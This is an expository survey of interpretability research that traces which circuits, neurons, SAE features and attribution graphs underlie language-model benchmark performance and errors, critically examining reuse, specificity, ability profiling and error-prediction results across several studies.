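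For each of 1,000 questions per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that question's circuit, *C*_q. The task circuit, *S*, contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a question's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{|S\cap C_q|}{|C_q|}$$

If a question's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them are in the task circuit, that question's share is 75%. If every question's circuit were a random 10% of the model, almost no unit would appear in half of them, and reuse would be near zero.

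The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses without one of the other five tasks' circuits. If ARC's accuracy falls by 50 percentage points without its own circuit and by an average of 45 points without another task's circuit, the gap is 5 points. The table gives both measures for whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and for single MLP neurons.

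| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The same components recur on most questions, but with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit lowers performance about as much as removing the task's own. Neurons show the opposite pattern. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

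High reuse of components is less meaningful than it seems, because EAP-IG strongly favors MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers, and a typical question's circuit contains 20 to 24 of those layers and at most a few heads. Circuits that include nearly every MLP layer will look alike whatever the question or task. The random control for this model is also weaker, because it should contain as many MLP layers as the circuit does, and too few remain outside the circuit to build it.

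Low reuse may likewise exaggerate how much neuron circuits vary. The top 10% is about 24,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only 100 to 200 for agreement in a larger model. Most of the 24,000 may contribute so little that their ranking is largely noise, which would lower reuse even if a small core stayed the same. Neurons were still far less consistent than components when only the top 1% were kept, but even that is about 2,400 neurons, many more than Arora and colleagues used. The few neurons that did recur were important. Removing them reduced accuracy more than removing a random set did, by an average of about half the original accuracy.

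The attribution method affected the component circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A claim that particular heads produce a benchmark score is therefore weak if it rests on one method's ranking.

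The ARC results also provide little evidence about scientific knowledge, because Li and Subramani used the corrupted questions that only reorder the options. The color questions use the same kind of corruption, but their neuron circuits barely overlapped with those for ARC, so tasks with the same format don't necessarily share a circuit.

### Do features combine both properties?

A good feature should represent one general property, so one might hope that features are both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each layer. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with average gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy, respectively. Feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

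Consistency improved only slightly, with average reuse of 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. Reuse of components was at least 91% on every task. Larger dictionaries, with about 65,000 features per layer, did not increase reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them. So in this model, features give a shorter description of a task's circuit but still leave out most of what each question uses. The other four models have not been tested this way, and none of the six tasks requires the model to generate reasoning.

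### Modular groups of neurons

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a more orderly arrangement in larger models. They traced 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

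For each task, Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to the MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt. They added up each neuron's scores over all questions and kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. The neurons kept for tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

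They then tested whether one task's neurons affected accuracy on another task. While a model worked on the second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with their values on a counterfactual prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. Replacing the activations of language neurons had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains. For social reasoning neurons, accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

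This is compatible with the finding that circuits for different tasks are mostly the same, because that finding concerns whole components rather than individual neurons. In Han and colleagues' models, neurons from all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. An MLP layer therefore contains neurons for several kinds of task, and removing it harms them all. Both studies found that the neurons themselves are fairly task-specific.

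Han and colleagues did not measure how often a neuron recurs across questions, so the studies also do not conflict about consistency. A neuron can enter their top 0.1% by having a large effect on a few questions. The damage to other tasks shows that some of the selected neurons have a wider role, which is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that a small group of recurring neurons mattered.

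Han and colleagues' results conflict with Li and Subramani's on one point. Han and colleagues found substantial sharing within the domain that includes both addition and logic, while Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between neuron circuits except for the two ARC sets. The smaller models may be too bad at logic to show the sharing. Gemma 2 2B got 51% of the Boolean test questions right, which is about chance. Han and colleagues similarly found that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Tracing addition and Boolean logic in a larger model with Li and Subramani's method would test this explanation.

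How modular the neurons look also depends on how many the researchers select:

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

Some convergence is inevitable because larger sets from the same model must share more neurons, but the interventions also became less selective. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the top 5% of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in the same domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The four groups therefore have distinct cores, but they don't divide the whole model into separate modules.

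The size of the effects also depends heavily on the replacement values. On formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual values lowered within-domain accuracy by 32.9 points, while zeros lowered it by only 6.2. Counterfactual values carry evidence for a wrong answer, so they can push the model toward that answer as well as remove information. Shared formats may explain some of the overlap, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so their neuron groups cannot explain its mistakes.

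### Which abilities does a benchmark use?

If different abilities rely on different parts of a model, one could remove the parts for one ability and see which benchmark scores drop. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried this with ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of stored knowledge. They used a language model to write 2,000 four-option questions for each ability. Ten human reviewers classified a sample of the questions and chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

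The units here are individual weights instead of activations. Kim and colleagues scored each weight by the absolute value of its gradient times the weight itself, which estimates how much the loss on an ability's questions would change if the weight were zero. They then set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero and ran the model on ten benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score (AIS) is the share of above-chance performance that the model loses:

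$$\text{AIS}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after ablation}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{chance accuracy}}$$

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 75% to 70%, the AIS is 5/50 = 0.10. The table gives some of the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LogiQA contains questions about logical passages, and in HumanEval and MBPP the model writes short Python programs.

| Ability removed | GSM8K | ARC Challenge | LogiQA | HumanEval | MBPP |
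|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 0.012 | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Stored knowledge | 0.091 | 0.008 | −0.010 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Relations between entities | 0.087 | 0.018 | −0.007 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
| Analogies | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

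Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks combine several abilities, and that a label such as "math" or "logic" describes a benchmark poorly. That may well be true, but the scores also raise doubts about the ability labels. On GSM8K's word problems, quantitative reasoning tied for sixth place with spatial reasoning. On ARC Challenge's science questions, stored knowledge had one of the two lowest scores. These benchmarks may require those abilities less than one would expect, or the selected weights may not correspond to the abilities.

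Kim and colleagues compare each ablated model only with the intact one. It would help most to also compare it with a model that has the same number of random or generally important MLP weights set to zero. On MBPP, all ten ablations gave scores between 0.09 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that programming needs a broad range of skills, but general damage to the model would produce the same pattern. The questions in all ten diagnostic sets also have four answer options, so the selected weights may partly reflect that format.

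The negative scores are too small to give much support to explanations such as Kim and colleagues' suggestion that irrelevant knowledge can mislead the model on LogiQA. By the formula, a score of −0.010 on a four-option test corresponds to a gain of less than one percentage point, even if the original accuracy was 100%. The lowest score on WinoGrande, a two-option test of pronoun resolution, was −0.0016, a gain of less than a tenth of a point.

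Some published AIS values are also inconsistent with the published accuracies. Removing the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, an open-ended question set, from 17.9% to 12.0%. With a chance level of zero, that gives an AIS of 0.33, but the published score is 0.088. For the same ablation on GSM8K, the accuracies give 0.049, but the published score is 0.072. Until someone resolves these differences, the profiles are better treated as suggestions of what to test than as measurements.

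Kim and colleagues rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 1, then compared three models using a similarity measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. The average similarity was 0.64, which they compare with a reference line at 0.5. However, as they define the measure, two unrelated profiles with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would typically score above 0.8, so 0.64 is not evidence that the models share a profile.

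### Features that predict wrong answers

A benchmark trace might also explain why a model gets particular questions wrong. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features linked to errors in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They used eight multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, and presented each question with three prompt templates and up to four answer orders. They kept all versions of a question in the same data split, so they tested on new questions rather than new versions of the same ones.

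Features at the last prompt token predicted whether the answer was wrong with an average AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Features from the answer options scored 0.662, and those from the question alone scored 0.569. The features were better at predicting how evenly the model spread its probability over the options than at predicting the margin, so much of what they detect may be uncertainty, without information about its cause.

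### Screening out multiple-choice artifacts

A feature can also predict errors because it responds to the test format. For example, if a model tends to choose A, a feature that is active when the right answer is D will predict errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues screened for four kinds of artifact:

| Artifact | What they hold fixed | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Question and template | How much of the remaining variation in activation the correct letter explains |
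| Prompt | Question and answer order | How much of the remaining variation the template explains |
| Order | Question and template | How much of the feature's total variation remains when only the answer order changes |
| Text | Nothing | The feature's strongest association with topic, length or wording |

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 when A is correct and 0 when B, C or D is. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves 3, −1, −1 and −1. If this happens on every question, the correct letter explains all the remaining variation, and the feature gets the highest possible letter score. A feature that has an activation of 4 on a photosynthesis question in every answer order does well on the letter and order screens, but it may fail the text screen because it responds to a topic. The text screen can thus remove features that represent relevant knowledge as well as artifacts.

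Nourbakhsh and colleagues converted each of the four scores to a percentile among the tested features and rejected a feature if any percentile was above 80. Failing the screen doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact, since the percentiles are relative. If the four scores were unrelated, about 59% of features (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail in any one setting. Of the 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this screen and several other requirements, such as being active on enough prompts and predicting errors in at least two datasets.

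They applied the same screen to features chosen by HalluSAE, another method for detecting false or unsupported answers. Of the 711 features its classifier used, 679 (95.5%) failed in every setting in which it selected them, far above the 59% expected from unrelated scores. A typical feature was also active on 58% of prompts, which is too often to be called sparse. HalluSAE's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.775, but one trained on randomly chosen features reached 0.761. Good prediction is therefore not evidence that a method has found features specific to errors.

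### Editing the features that passed

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then chose 55 of the remaining features whose decoder directions pointed most strongly toward the logit of the right answer or the strongest wrong answer. This criterion measures only a feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later layers. For each combination of feature, dataset and position in the prompt, they took up to ten test prompts on which the feature was most active and tried five edits to its activation: setting it to zero, setting it to its mean, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

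| Where they edited | Features | Edits tested | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Last prompt token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
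| Last prompt token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

For the question and options together, editing the selected features corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features that were also active. The difference is statistically significant. But editing the selected features corrected 35 wrong answers and turned 36 right answers wrong, so it did not improve accuracy.

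Even the threefold advantage shrinks if each combination of a feature and a prompt counts only once. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations, because several of the five edits often corrected the same answer. The eight corrections from random features came from eight combinations. Counted this way, the rates are about 0.38% and 0.29% for random features.

At the last prompt token, the selected features affected the margin less than random ones, even though features predicted errors better there than in the question or the options. HalluSAE's features changed the margin there by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much, but did not correct significantly more answers. The direction of the effects was also unstable across templates and answer orders. A feature that helps with one version of a question may hurt with another, which seriously weakens any claim that it causes errors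 in general.

These results do not rule out a larger role for groups of features. The 1-billion-parameter model answered about 56% of prompts incorrectly, and it gave a wrong option a probability of at least 0.70 on 52% of all prompts. On those prompts, the right option has a probability of at most 0.30, so the margin is at most ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. An edit that typically moves the margin by less than 0.2 is unlikely to correct such an answer. Editing many features together, chosen by their attribution scores on the margin, would better test whether the errors depend on them.

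### Finding wrong reasoning steps from the graph

Errors in a written solution are easier to locate because one can examine each step. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution graphs look different when a step is wrong. They trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and built a graph for every step of its solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems. A program checked the steps in the first two tasks, while a larger language model judged the GSM8K steps, with manual review of a substantial sample.

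They pruned each graph and summarized it with a fixed list of numbers. These included the number of active features, their activations and influence on the output, how densely the nodes connect, and the probability of the output token. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong steps from these numbers. The table gives its AUROC for each combination of training and test data, along with that of the best of ten methods that use the model's output probabilities or ordinary activations.

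| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss. They are much less useful for finding errors in practice on GSM8K, where catching 95% of wrong steps would also flag about 80% of correct ones. On the Boolean task, only 0.2% of steps were wrong, so out of 10,000 steps, one would have to flag about 7,900 correct ones to catch 19 of the 20 errors.

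The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57, although GSM8K also requires arithmetic, and one trained on Boolean expressions did worse than chance. Apparently no single pattern marks faulty reasoning. For arithmetic and GSM8K, training on all three tasks worked about as well as training on the target task alone, so one classifier can learn several patterns if it has examples of each.

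"Graph shape" is also a somewhat misleading description of what the classifier uses, because the most useful information seems to be how strongly features are active and how much they influence the output, rather than how they connect. On arithmetic, removing the features' activations and influence lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. Removing overall statistics, such as the output probability and the number of active features, lowered it to 0.90, and removing the measures of how nodes connect lowered it only to 0.91.

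To find what causes errors, and not only predict them, Zhao and colleagues examined a mistake in evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. In the graph, they found an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and continued from that point, the model added 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening an underactive feature.

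These cases show that changing one feature can correct a reasoning step, but not how often this works. The researchers chose the examples after studying the graphs, and a different edit might also have disrupted the faulty multiplication. Counting only corrections would also make the edits in the Gemma 3 study look like a successful repair method. A full test would apply a fixed rule to every flagged step, count new errors as well as corrections, and repeat this with equally active features that aren't highlighted in the graph.

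### What a benchmark average hides

Averaging over a benchmark can hide features that matter on only a few questions and rank general features above them. Suppose a benchmark has ten equally common kinds of question. Each kind depends on its own feature, which adds 1.0 to the margin on those questions and nothing on the others. An eleventh feature detects the multiple-choice format and adds 0.3 to every margin. Each specialized feature averages 0.1 and the format feature averages 0.3, so the format feature ranks first, even though a specialized feature contributes more than three times as much on every question.

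Li and Subramani's feature circuits suggest that this is a real problem for benchmarks. In Gemma 2 2B, the recurring features made up 22% of a question's circuit on IOI and 29% on the color questions, both of which use templates. On the two ARC sets, where the questions vary much more, the figure was between 2% and 5%. An average ranking therefore leaves out most of the circuit for any particular ARC question. The model may still solve these questions in similar ways, because different circuits can implement the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying.

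Even questions built from the same template can depend on different features. On IOI, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the questions, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each question's own top 10% of features, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which means its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ from question to question. The second intervention removed many more features, between about 1,000 and 3,000, so some of its effect may come from general damage to the model.

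The opposite problem occurs when a component ranks highly on every benchmark because the model depends on it whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP layers and three attention heads) belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. One of those heads directed 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the rest of the prompt, a common pattern with no obvious connection to any of the tasks. Removing such components would lower an ARC score along with most other scores.

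Grouping the questions before averaging would make the specialized features easier to find. Researchers could cluster questions that have similar attribution scores across features, then rank the features within each cluster. In the example with ten kinds of question, this would raise each specialized feature's average from 0.1 to 1.0 in its own cluster and leave the format feature at 0.3. They could then test whether the clusters reflect real differences by ablating each cluster's top features on new questions from every cluster. If each cluster's features matter mainly for that cluster's questions, the model probably relies on different features for different kinds of question.
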